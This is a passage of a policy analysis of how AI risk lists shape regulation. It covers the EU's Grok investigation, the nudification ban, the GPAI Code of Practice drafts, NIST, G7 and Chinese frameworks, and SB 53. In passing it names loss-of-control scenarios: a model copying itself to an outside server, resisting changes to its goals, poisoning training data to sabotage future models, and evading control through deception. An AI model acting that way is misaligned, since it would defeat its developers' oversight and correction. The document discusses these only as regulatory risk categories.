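*EC probes Grok, X* (Mann, 2026) gives the legal basis as Articles 34 and 35, plus the reporting duty in Article 42. No older discrimination or privacy law was involved, so the case is a proper test of whether the list itself provides grounds for enforcement.

The general wording helped the Commission get started. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told the German broadcaster DW that the DSA's broad risk categories let the Commission respond to new harms as AI changes. The feature that digitally undressed people didn't exist when the DSA became law in 2022, so a list that named only the image tools of that time might have missed it.

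The Commission had also used its powers before the formal investigation. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that the Commission asked X for information about Grok the previous September. In January, the Commission ordered X to keep its records on Grok through 2026.

It is harder to credit the DSA with changing Grok. On 14 January, twelve days before the investigation opened, X announced that xAI, Grok's developer, had restricted image editing and blocked images of people in revealing clothing where such images were illegal. Authorities in Britain, Ireland, France and India were demanding answers at about the same time, so X may have been responding to any of them, or to bad publicity. Jones, also at DW, reports that a senior Commission official welcomed the changes but said they hadn't resolved all the risks.

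The case was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. The Commission had not fined X over Grok, and neither Vergnolle nor Scott and Jahangir mention any preliminary findings against it. So far the Commission has used the duty to obtain information and preserve evidence. That is useful, but the Commission has yet to establish that X broke the law.

The delay doesn't seem to be unique to the EU. The UK regulator Ofcom also opened an investigation in January, under a different law, and in October it was still deciding whether it had grounds for a provisional finding. It had obtained one improvement by then, after its staff found that accounts with no age check could sometimes reach pornography on X. The developer had also put new limits on the separate Grok app for British users, but Reuters had found that Grok would still make sexualized images of people when told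 they hadn't consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

### Why X's risk assessments missed Grok

Vergnolle read three of X's annual reports and found that X had not assessed Grok as a risk in any of them. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". X's sections on protecting minors were mostly about checking users' ages and limiting children's access to the platform, which does not protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

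X's report for 2026 acknowledges that AI features make synthetic intimate images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that X mostly described this as a problem with content made elsewhere.

X left Grok out of its risk assessment altogether, which dilution doesn't explain very well. If X's staff had been too busy with elections and hate speech to study Grok properly, the assessment would probably have included a short, poor section on it. Vergnolle argues that X misjudged what the assessment had to cover. She found that Grok comes in three variants and concludes that it is either part of X's service or a related system, and Article 34 covers both. X may disagree, and the Commission hasn't ruled on the point.

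Understaffing at the developer was probably a bigger problem than the length of any list. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Removing a few entries from X's list would hardly have helped a team that small. The multitask model in the section on attention and effort assumes that a team has a reasonable amount of effort to divide, and this team may have had almost none.

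An AI risk list should define the products it covers as carefully as the risks. If a company can decide for itself that a chatbot is outside the assessment, the list has no effect on that chatbot.

The timing matters even more for catastrophic risks. The Commission opened its case after the images had spread. Late enforcement can still protect future victims of abusive images, but it would be close to useless against an AI-assisted biological attack. The only part of the DSA that would help there is the duty to assess a feature before deployment. The Commission official said there were grounds to believe X had skipped that assessment when it introduced Grok's features in Europe. The DSA didn't require X to wait for approval, so X could deploy the features first and dispute the assessment later. A duty to assess catastrophic risks would need a way for an authority to notice a missing assessment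 in time, such as a rule that a developer can't release a model until the authority has received the assessment.

### The specific ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

While the Grok case continued, the EU also passed a ban on "nudifier" systems. Members of the European Parliament proposed the ban, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes, and added it to a bill already under negotiation that changed parts of the EU's AI Act.

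| Date in 2026 | General duties under the DSA | Specific ban under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | The Commission opens its Grok investigation | No ban exists |
| 7 May | The investigation continues | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement |
| 27 July | The investigation continues | The ban becomes law, with a grace period |
| 2 December | The Commission questions app stores and other services about nudification apps | The ban starts to apply |
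| 3 December | No decision on Grok | Guidelines are still in draft |

The general list allowed the Commission to act about ten months before the ban applied. It did not lead to a decision any sooner, since the legislature wrote, agreed and brought in a new prohibition while the Commission was still investigating. This comparison slightly favours the ban because the bill was already under way, and a new law on intimate images alone would probably have taken longer. The ban covers only conduct from 2 December onwards, so the DSA remains the EU's route for penalizing X over what happened in January.

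The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the ban's three parts. The first two bar companies from selling AI systems whose purpose is to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and systems that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. The third applies to deployers.

Vergnolle doubts that the ban was necessary. She asks whether Europe should add new provisions when it could vigorously enforce the ones it has. She has a point about X, because the existing duties already seem to cover its conduct.

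However, the DSA couldn't do everything the ban does. The ban applies to a small company that runs a nudification app for 200,000 people, but Article 34 doesn't, because the company is far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. Even for a very large platform, enforcing Article 34 takes a long investigation into whether the company assessed and reduced a risk well enough. Under the ban, an authority can instead ask whether the system makes the images and whether reasonable safeguards were in place. Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament who led the negotiations, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty" before the ban.

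Victims also get a more direct route. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can complain to the authorities or go straight to court. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. This is only slightly above the DSA's maximum, so the ban's advantage is mostly in who can start a case and what they have to prove.

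The ban isn't entirely clear either, because "reasonable" safety measures will need interpretation. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. A developer could argue for a long time that its filter was reasonable, especially if users keep finding new ways around it.

The ban and the DSA's general duty work better together than Vergnolle's question suggests. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, which Article 34 lists. The ban makes the apps illegal, and the general duty lets the Commission put pressure on the companies through which most people find them.

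## Which listed risks must be assessed: the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives some of its listed risks more legal force than others, whereas the Digital Services Act gives all of its listed risks the same force. Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code for the European Commission to help companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter binds only signatories that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market.

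The final text of that chapter appeared in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, specifies four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It also lists discrimination, privacy and abusive imagery, but a signatory must assess these in full only if it concludes that they are systemic risks of its own model.

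The chairs call the Code voluntary in their statement on the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text. But Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether or not it signs the Code. Following the Code is one way for a provider to show that it does this, but it isn't conclusive proof.

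### How the list changed

Accounts differ on when the list first had two groups, so it helps to compare the drafts themselves.

| Version | Risks named as systemic | Duty concerning other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Signatories may identify others |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five: cyber offence, CBRN, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Signatories must consider others |
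| Third draft, March 2025 | Four: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Signatories must select others if they are reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must search for others in a set process and assess any they find to be systemic |

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to the US think tank CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. It already had two groups of risks, six that signatories would treat as systemic and others that they could add, such as large-scale privacy infringements. Even the duty on the six risks was fairly loose, since signatories were to work out which risks were particularly relevant to their model. Abusive imagery was in neither group, and the drafters asked readers how to deal with it.

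The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), which the European Commission dates to 19 December, listed the two groups under separate headings. Signatories had to include five "selected" risks in their assessment and consider an additional group. The additional group still contained privacy infringements and now also covered child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The selected risks fell from six to five because the drafters put automated AI research under loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight".

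Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removes discrimination from the risks that must be assessed and lists it with privacy and abusive imagery among other risks "for potential consideration". The Commission published the draft on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The draft also restores the earlier name for loss of control because readers had found it clearer.

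The third draft removed discrimination from the compulsory list, but privacy and abusive imagery had never been on it, so the claim that the draft made rights risks optional is only partly true. Each version strengthened the duty to look for risks in the second group.

### Why the drafters moved discrimination

The drafters gave two reasons. The first comes from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which has three parts:

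- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of negative effects on such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights.
- It can spread at scale through the companies that build on a model.

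In the notes to the third draft, the drafters say they sharpened the list to focus on risks that meet the first condition. CBRN risks fit it easily, because a weak model can't give an expert much help with a weapon. Bias fits it less well, since a company can screen job applicants unfairly with quite a simple model. The second draft had also defined the risk of discrimination in terms of a model's "propensities", meaning how it tends to behave, whereas the legal definition depends on what a model can do. That wording probably made discrimination easier to remove.

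However, this test doesn't clearly separate the four compulsory risks from the rest. Even fairly weak models can write manipulative messages, and privacy may fit the test better than the drafters recognized. In comments on the first draft, CDT Europe, a Brussels organization that works on human rights in technology policy, cites research showing that language models memorize more of their training data as their capacity grows. The most capable models may therefore be the likeliest to reveal personal data.

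A similar argument applies to discrimination. Employers are more likely to let a capable model judge applicants than a weak one, so the same degree of bias could affect many more people. But it is debatable whether this makes the risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities or only more widespread because of them.

The drafters' second reason was that other laws could deal with some risks better. They stressed that they considered these risks serious, and pointed to the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The argument is most convincing for abusive imagery, particularly since the AI Act's ban on nudification systems began to apply in December 2026, although that ban didn't exist when the drafters made the argument.

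It is less convincing for discrimination. Rules on AI systems apply to the finished product, such as a hiring tool, and the Code applies to the model underneath it. If a hundred companies build hiring tools on the same biased model, each has to find and correct the bias, even though the model's developer might have been able to reduce it once for all of them. The Digital Services Act doesn't fill this gap, because Article 34 places no duties on a developer that only sells access to a model.

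The multitask model from the section on attention and effort helps show how much depends on these other laws. In its example where two tasks compete for staff (g = 0.5), the rare harm got only 0.13 units of effort. Suppose the Code raises the reward for work on that harm from 0.6 to 1.

| Reward for work on the frequent harm | Effort on the frequent harm | Effort on the rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Other laws keep it at 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
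| It falls to 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

If other laws still require the team to address bias, a stronger duty to assess catastrophic risks leads it to split its attention fairly evenly between the two. If they don't, the team neglects bias as badly as it used to neglect catastrophic risks. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that drafters should check that other laws actually cover a present harm before taking it off a compulsory list.

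### What critics said about rights risks

When discrimination was still on the list, CDT Europe objected that the first draft of the Code favoured theoretical safety risks over risks to fundamental rights that researchers had already documented. It called this prioritization "backwards", though it accepted that the Code should weigh both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

CDT Europe made the dilution claim about present harms, arguing that CBRN and loss of control would draw money and staff away from bias and privacy. It reasoned that providers would prioritize whatever the Code singled out, and it was especially concerned about small companies and open-source projects with few resources. That seems plausible, but CDT Europe offered no data on how any company had divided its budget.

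Part of CDT Europe's argument is also dated, because it relied on 2024 research that found little evidence that the models of the time added danger beyond existing technology. Repeating the complaint now would require evidence about current models. CDT Europe's evidence that models are biased doesn't depend on forecasts of added danger.

CDT Europe asked for several changes, and most of them failed:

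| Request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Broaden discrimination by dropping the words "large-scale" and "illegal" | The second draft kept both words and excluded intentional misuse, and the third moved discrimination to the optional group |
| Add child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | They entered the optional group in the second draft |
| Add invasions of privacy and mass surveillance | They stayed in the optional group, where the first draft had already named them, though the second draft required signatories to consider them |
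| Put the least speculative risks first, or explain that the order means nothing | The final list begins with CBRN and loss of control, with no note on the order |

CDT Europe also warned that listing a risk can itself threaten rights. A company told to prevent disinformation might suppress legitimate political speech, and one told to prevent CBRN risks might block useful research. CDT Europe admitted that its own proposals had this problem, since measures against abusive images could interfere with sex education. Drafters who require companies to assess a risk to rights therefore still have to define that risk carefully.

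The objections to the third draft were more about the law. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the AI Act whose examples of systemic risk largely follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The recital mentions harmful bias and harm to privacy, but neither was on the selected list. In separate letters, civil-society groups and some of the AI Act's negotiators made the related objection that assessing risks to rights was never meant to be voluntary.

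They had a good point about what the legislators intended. Legislators who gave bias as an example of systemic risk presumably thought it could meet their own definition, which is hard to reconcile with an interpretation of "specific to high-impact capabilities" that nearly always excludes bias. But listing an example in a recital doesn't mean that every company must assess it for every model.

Calling the assessment "voluntary" overstated the change. Under the third draft, a signatory still had to select a systemic risk of discrimination for assessment if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The practical problem was that the company would decide whether the risk met these conditions, and would have more work to do if it decided that it did.

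### What a company must do under the final text

Some readers think the final text no longer distinguishes between risks, while others think four risks must always be assessed. The wording supports the second reading, although there is a reason for the first.

Appendix 1.1 names five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The text no longer includes the phrase "for potential consideration". A reader who stopped there could reasonably think that the two groups had merged.

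But Appendix 1.4 then sets out the four specified systemic risks, and Measure 2.1, which covers how signatories identify systemic risks, treats them differently. Its first part is a process for finding risks of the five types, and its second part simply adds the specified four.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that can work unattended for long periods, and that employers will also use to screen job applicants. It has to treat loss of control as follows:

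1. It identifies loss of control as a systemic risk. It can't skip this step by arguing that its model is too weak or too well behaved.
2. It develops scenarios, such as the model copying itself to an outside server or resisting a change to its goals.
3. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

For discrimination, it has to do more before it knows whether a full assessment is necessary:

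1. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. It has to draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include non-discrimination, and take into account incidents involving similar models.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on that list. The Code names discriminatory bias as a possible source.
3. It decides whether discrimination is a systemic risk of this model. If it decides that it is, it moves on to scenarios, tests and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable, as it did for loss of control. If not, the Code requires none of those steps for discrimination.

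The last decision depends on three "essential characteristics", which repeat the conditions in the AI Act's definition. Our company would probably find that unfair hiring can have a large impact and spread through the many employers that use its model. It might still conclude that bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because older and weaker models are biased too. The Code also lists contributing characteristics, and discrimination has one of them, because the risk grows with a model's reach. But the word "essential" suggests that these can't make up for failing one of the three conditions.

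Under the Code, every company must assess the four specified risks, but it decides for itself which of the others to assess. A company has a reason to leave a risk out, because each additional systemic risk brings more tests and another possible obstacle to release. X made a comparable judgement when it left Grok out of its risk assessments under the Digital Services Act.

The company can't make the decision entirely in private, because it must describe its identification process in a Model Report that it prepares for the Commission's AI Office before releasing the model. An official could then ask why discrimination isn't among the identified risks. That is a useful safeguard, but a description of how a company looked for a risk is much weaker evidence than test results.

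The two groups don't closely match the distinction between present harms and catastrophic risks. Major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure and concentration of power are examples in Appendix 1.1, so a company could decide that none of them is a systemic risk of its model. Harmful manipulation is in the compulsory group, although people already use AI to deceive others. Its definition also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics (such as race or sex), so companies must still assess a small part of the discrimination problem.

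### How strong the compulsory duty is

The duty for the four specified risks goes well beyond considering them, and Samwald and colleagues set it out in some detail.

For each specified risk, a company must define measurable risk tiers, which are levels of danger based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the current model has reached. The company must also state what safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

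The third draft gives two examples of an unacceptable risk tier. For cyber offence, it might be a model that can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organization, at no more than the cost of human experts. For loss of control, it might be a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data. The draft doesn't endorse these particular thresholds, but the examples show how a company could turn a broad list entry into something it can test.

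A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards fail. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and it must add safeguards and reassess the risks. In most cases it must also give independent evaluators access to the model, including a version with as few safety measures as possible.

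These requirements are much more demanding than the suggested actions in NIST's profile. They are good evidence that a list can include discrimination and privacy without weakening the duties on CBRN. But the drafters did this partly by shortening the compulsory list, so the Code can't show whether they would have agreed on equally strong duties for ten or twelve risks.

The same duties mostly apply to any other risk that a company identifies as systemic. If it identifies discrimination as one, it has to test for it and can't proceed unless the result is acceptable. The main difference is that a company must use risk tiers for the four specified risks but may use other criteria for the rest if tiers aren't suitable. This is sensible, because it may be hard to describe bias as a series of capability levels. A better criterion could be a limit on the gap between error rates for different groups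 of applicants.

The duty's weakness is that companies set their own thresholds. The second draft would have required risk tiers on a fixed scale that allowed comparisons between signatories. The drafters dropped this requirement from the third draft because it conflicted with letting companies define tiers in different ways. Two companies could therefore find the same capability in their models and disagree about whether it is acceptable. A separate law on biological weapons might have set one threshold for everyone, although legislators would have had to agree on it and keep it up to date.

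The Code also doesn't require equal effort on all four risks. Signatories may adjust the depth of their work to the size of each risk, and they needn't repeat earlier assessments that still apply. A company might spend most of its budget on cyber offence and do relatively little on manipulation, but it can't leave manipulation out.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A company that breaks a promise in the Code doesn't automatically break the law, because the binding duty is in Article 55. Signatories still have to give the AI Office evidence, including their unredacted safety framework and their Model Reports. These reports must contain all the evaluation results needed to understand a model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

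Article 55 covers every systemic risk equally, but the duty to assess is easier to enforce for the risks the Code specifies. Loss of control is one of these, so if a signatory's report contains nothing on it, an official can see at once that something is missing. Discrimination isn't specified, so an official who finds it missing must first show that the company was wrong to conclude that the risk wasn't systemic, which means arguing over what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means.

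It is unclear which of the listed risks the Commission has pursued since August, or whether any signatory has identified a rights risk as systemic in its published framework. Critics fear that companies will ignore risks they aren't required to assess. Their case would be weaker if several companies had identified discrimination or privacy as a systemic risk and stronger if none had, though a company could still be testing for bias under another policy.

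The AI Office may be able to strengthen the case for assessing rights risks without changing the list. When signatories look for systemic risks, they have to consider relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. If the Office published evidence that bias in the most capable models causes harm that weaker models don't, a company would find it much harder to leave discrimination out. The Office suggested something similar in a note to the second draft, saying that parts of the risk list might fit better in its own guidelines. Guidelines could also reach companies that never signed the Code, because the definition of systemic risk applies to them too.

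## Did listing give catastrophic risks official standing, and did it last?

Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice must now assess loss of control and CBRN risks. Defenders of combined lists would like to credit earlier lists for this, arguing that once a government names a catastrophic risk alongside familiar harms such as bias, rules, staff and money follow.

A mention alone is weak evidence of official standing, because it takes a government almost no effort. A fairer test is whether a listed risk later gained a duty, a team or a budget, and whether anyone can trace that gain to the list, for example through copied wording or a legal instruction. Dates alone can't establish that link. Interest in catastrophic risks rose quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a new rule in 2024 might have arrived without any list.

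### One sentence in NIST's framework

In the United States, the effort to give catastrophic risks official standing began before ChatGPT, while NIST was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, the general guidance that the Generative AI Profile later supplemented. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the framework cover events with catastrophic consequences.

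They assumed that NIST had too few resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophes, so they wrote some themselves, in small pieces that NIST could paste in. Each piece had to be clear, affordable to follow and compatible with the risk management that businesses already do. NIST could reject one piece without losing the others. In one, they took NIST's existing scale for rating the damage from an event and added factors that could make the damage catastrophic. They postponed harder work, such as a profile for general-purpose AI.

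The proposal by Barrett and colleagues includes guidance on human rights as well as catastrophic risks. They argue that preventing a catastrophe is partly a matter of fairness, because its effects often fall hardest on disadvantaged people.

The final framework, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), mentions catastrophic risks once in 42 pages. The mention is part of the framework's most drastic advice, that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" when a system's risks are unacceptable. NIST's three examples include present harms as well as catastrophic risks: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present.

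However, NIST doesn't define a catastrophic risk or explain how to tell when one is present. The framework is voluntary, and each organization chooses how much risk it will tolerate. In a February 2023 revision, a month after the framework came out, Barrett and colleagues still thought NIST had treated catastrophic risks mainly as a challenge, without giving detailed guidance. It is also unclear how much they influenced the sentence, since NIST had already mentioned catastrophic risks in a 2021 concept paper.

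The sentence therefore put catastrophic risks in an official text but created no duty and provided no staff or money. Campaigners could still quote it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their systems are safe. It quotes the sentence and strongly agrees with it, but points out that companies are free to ignore NIST's framework.

Catastrophic risks gained more from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. The order was also a combined list, covering civil rights, privacy and workers' interests as well as biological weapons. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and it defined these models to include those that could evade human control through deception.

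NIST also wrote the Generative AI Profile because of this order. Barrett and colleagues had recommended a similar profile as a later step, but the order was the legal basis for NIST's. The test gives a better result here, with a duty to report and months of official work on a document with 31 CBRN actions.

### From Hiroshima to Brussels

The European route is easier to trace because drafters copied each other's words. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* to test major new models for five kinds of risk. In October, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* included a longer version of this list under its first action. The EU then used much of the same wording in the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Recital 110* page shows.

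| Risk | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | AI Act recital, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Adds nuclear weapons and a mention of non-state actors | Keeps nuclear weapons, drops non-state actors |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control of physical systems | Yes | Adds interference with critical infrastructure | Same as the G7 |
| Models copying themselves | Yes | Adds models training other models | Same as the G7 |
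| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy and disinformation | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chain reaction that could affect a whole city | No | Yes | Yes |
| Problems of control related to alignment with human intent | No | No | Yes |

The EU's drafters evidently worked from the G7's list rather than the White House's. The White House wrote of weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 left out the comma after "design", and the recital repeats the mistake. The recital also refers to "international approaches", which fits a G7 source.

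The last row has a different source. Its phrase about control and human intent came from the declaration that governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That declaration was mostly about extreme risks from the most advanced AI, but according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it also recognized wider concerns such as fairness and privacy.

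This recital explains what Article 55 of the AI Act means by systemic risk, though a recital doesn't create a duty by itself. The Code then set out detailed commitments on four such risks. This is the clearest case of a voluntary combined list helping to shape a binding duty.

Some of the wording also reached company policies. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), one of the frontier AI frameworks hosted by the evaluation organization METR, defines CBRN risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The White House had used almost the same phrase about barriers two years earlier.

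The copied wording is strong evidence that the recital's list came from the G7, but weaker evidence that the G7 caused European lawmakers to cover catastrophic risks. They might have done so anyway, in their own words. Still, three EU members belong to the G7, and it was probably easier to agree on a list that their governments had already accepted. Bias also entered the recital from the G7 list, but the Code's drafters later made its assessment depend on each company's own judgement, so companies didn't have equal duties for all the listed risks.

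Outside the EU, the Hiroshima list had less effect. The G7 named weapons and self-copying models alongside bias and privacy, without ranking them, and asked developers to pay attention to each "as appropriate". Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self replication risk* therefore went too far in 2023 when it called the list a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, more modestly call the wider package a promising sign of international alignment.

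The main follow-up has been a voluntary reporting form run by the OECD, which estimates that the form's seven sections take three to four hours in total to complete. A company with good records could report something useful in that time, but the form cannot replace an authority that examines test results.

### China's framework

TC260, China's most influential AI standards body, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. A summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, also titled *AI Safety Governance Framework*, lists both social discrimination and loss of control among the risks from using AI, though it's unclear which version the summary describes.

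The second version has more on catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, finds that it covers CBRN misuse and effects on jobs, and introduces a way to grade risks. Carnegie reports that the drafters discuss loss of human control and warn that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge by using AI systems that retrieve outside information. They propose keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets.

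China Daily reports that the second version also has a new category for wider risks to society, and the Communist Party remained as focused as before on what AI systems say. At least in the text, attention to jobs and political content didn't reduce attention to weapons.

China's list has given catastrophic risks recognition, and perhaps influence on standards, but the sources here do not establish that a Chinese developer now has a binding duty to test for loss of control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version of the framework as a "toolbox" whose main value was to prepare for more detailed rules. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, expected new standards to follow the framework within months. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the second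 version gives specific technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life.

### Could narrower documents have done it?

Catastrophic risks may owe their official standing to documents that cover little else, rather than to combined lists. The best evidence for this is a series of company promises and a California law.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk and wouldn't develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments include little about present harms beyond a general promise to study societal risks.

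*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

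The weak points matter especially for loss of control. Stelling and colleagues wanted safeguards, but companies mostly described open research directions. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

These scores cover written promises, so a company's practice could be better or worse. The researchers also set a demanding standard for a young field. Even so, the results count against critics of combined lists. The frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, so their vague commitments can't be blamed on competition from bias and privacy.

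California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish such a framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't cover bias or privacy.

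Stelling and colleagues note that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that writes a vague framework may be less likely to be fined than one that writes a precise framework, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

| Narrow instrument | Possible debt to a combined list |
|---|---|
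| Seoul commitments, 2024 | They repeat some of the companies' promises to the White House in 2023 |
| Company frameworks | Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before the Hiroshima Code but after the White House commitments |
| SB 53, 2025 | It requires developers to explain how they use national and international standards, which could include NIST's |

Combined lists contributed fairly little to company frameworks and SB 53. A company could have written its framework without one, and SB 53 developed from SB 1047, which was also narrow. Some of the first government funding also went to a fairly narrow body. In 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. The taskforce became the UK's AI Safety Institute that November.

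The rival explanation works well for the United States, where California's SB 53, a narrow bill, gives catastrophic risks much more force than NIST's sentence does. It works less well for Europe, because the EU's rules borrowed from a combined list. Stelling and colleagues identify the EU and California as the two jurisdictions whose rules refer to company frameworks.

### What lasted after January 2025

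President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended both the order's civil rights provisions and its requirement to report safety tests.

The 2024 Republican platform had called for repeal on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The first reason would have applied equally to an order that covered only CBRN and loss of control, so leaving out civil rights probably would not have saved the reporting duty. Any executive order is also easy to revoke. The Generative AI Profile survived the order that led to it, and NIST still listed it on its main page in June 2026.

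The British government changed its institute less drastically. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The last two are present harms. The government dropped the subjects that caused political arguments, rather than present harms as a whole.

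In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The announcement left out privacy and workforce skills, which had been in the original mandate, and didn't mention loss of control. "Demonstrable" could still include loss of control if officials accept tests or real incidents as proof. But sceptical officials could cite the word as a reason to leave it out, much as they could cite NIST's exclusion of speculative risks in 2024.

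### The order to revise NIST's framework

A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to a notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

There isn't much for this rewrite to remove from the 2023 framework. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" don't appear in its main text. The clearest references to diversity, equity and inclusion are in the heading of one of its 19 categories, which concerns an organization's workforce, and in an appendix that mentions experts in those subjects. NIST's description of the task doesn't include removing references to harmful bias or catastrophic risks.

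NIST could interpret the instruction more broadly, to cover the framework's passages on diverse teams and on the environmental effects of training AI models. More of the Generative AI Profile would be at risk if NIST revised it on the same principles, because information integrity, which includes disinformation, has more tags than any other risk in the profile.

The plan cut some entries from one combined list, but it also called on the renamed US centre to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. This gave official work to people who study weapons risks, and it shows that the plan didn't treat AI risk as a partisan invention.

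In August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, NIST still listed a revised version as in progress on its site. The sentence about stopping when catastrophic risks are present was still online in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023). NIST had also begun a new profile for operators of critical infrastructure, releasing a concept note in April 2026.

It is too early to tell whether NIST will keep the sentence. The old text remains official during a slow revision, but a compliance officer may hesitate to base a policy on wording that NIST could soon change. The delay could slightly weaken the whole framework, including parts that nobody in government has attacked.

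### The International AI Safety Report's narrower scope

Governments at Bletchley Park asked for an international scientific report on AI risks, and its second edition came out in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
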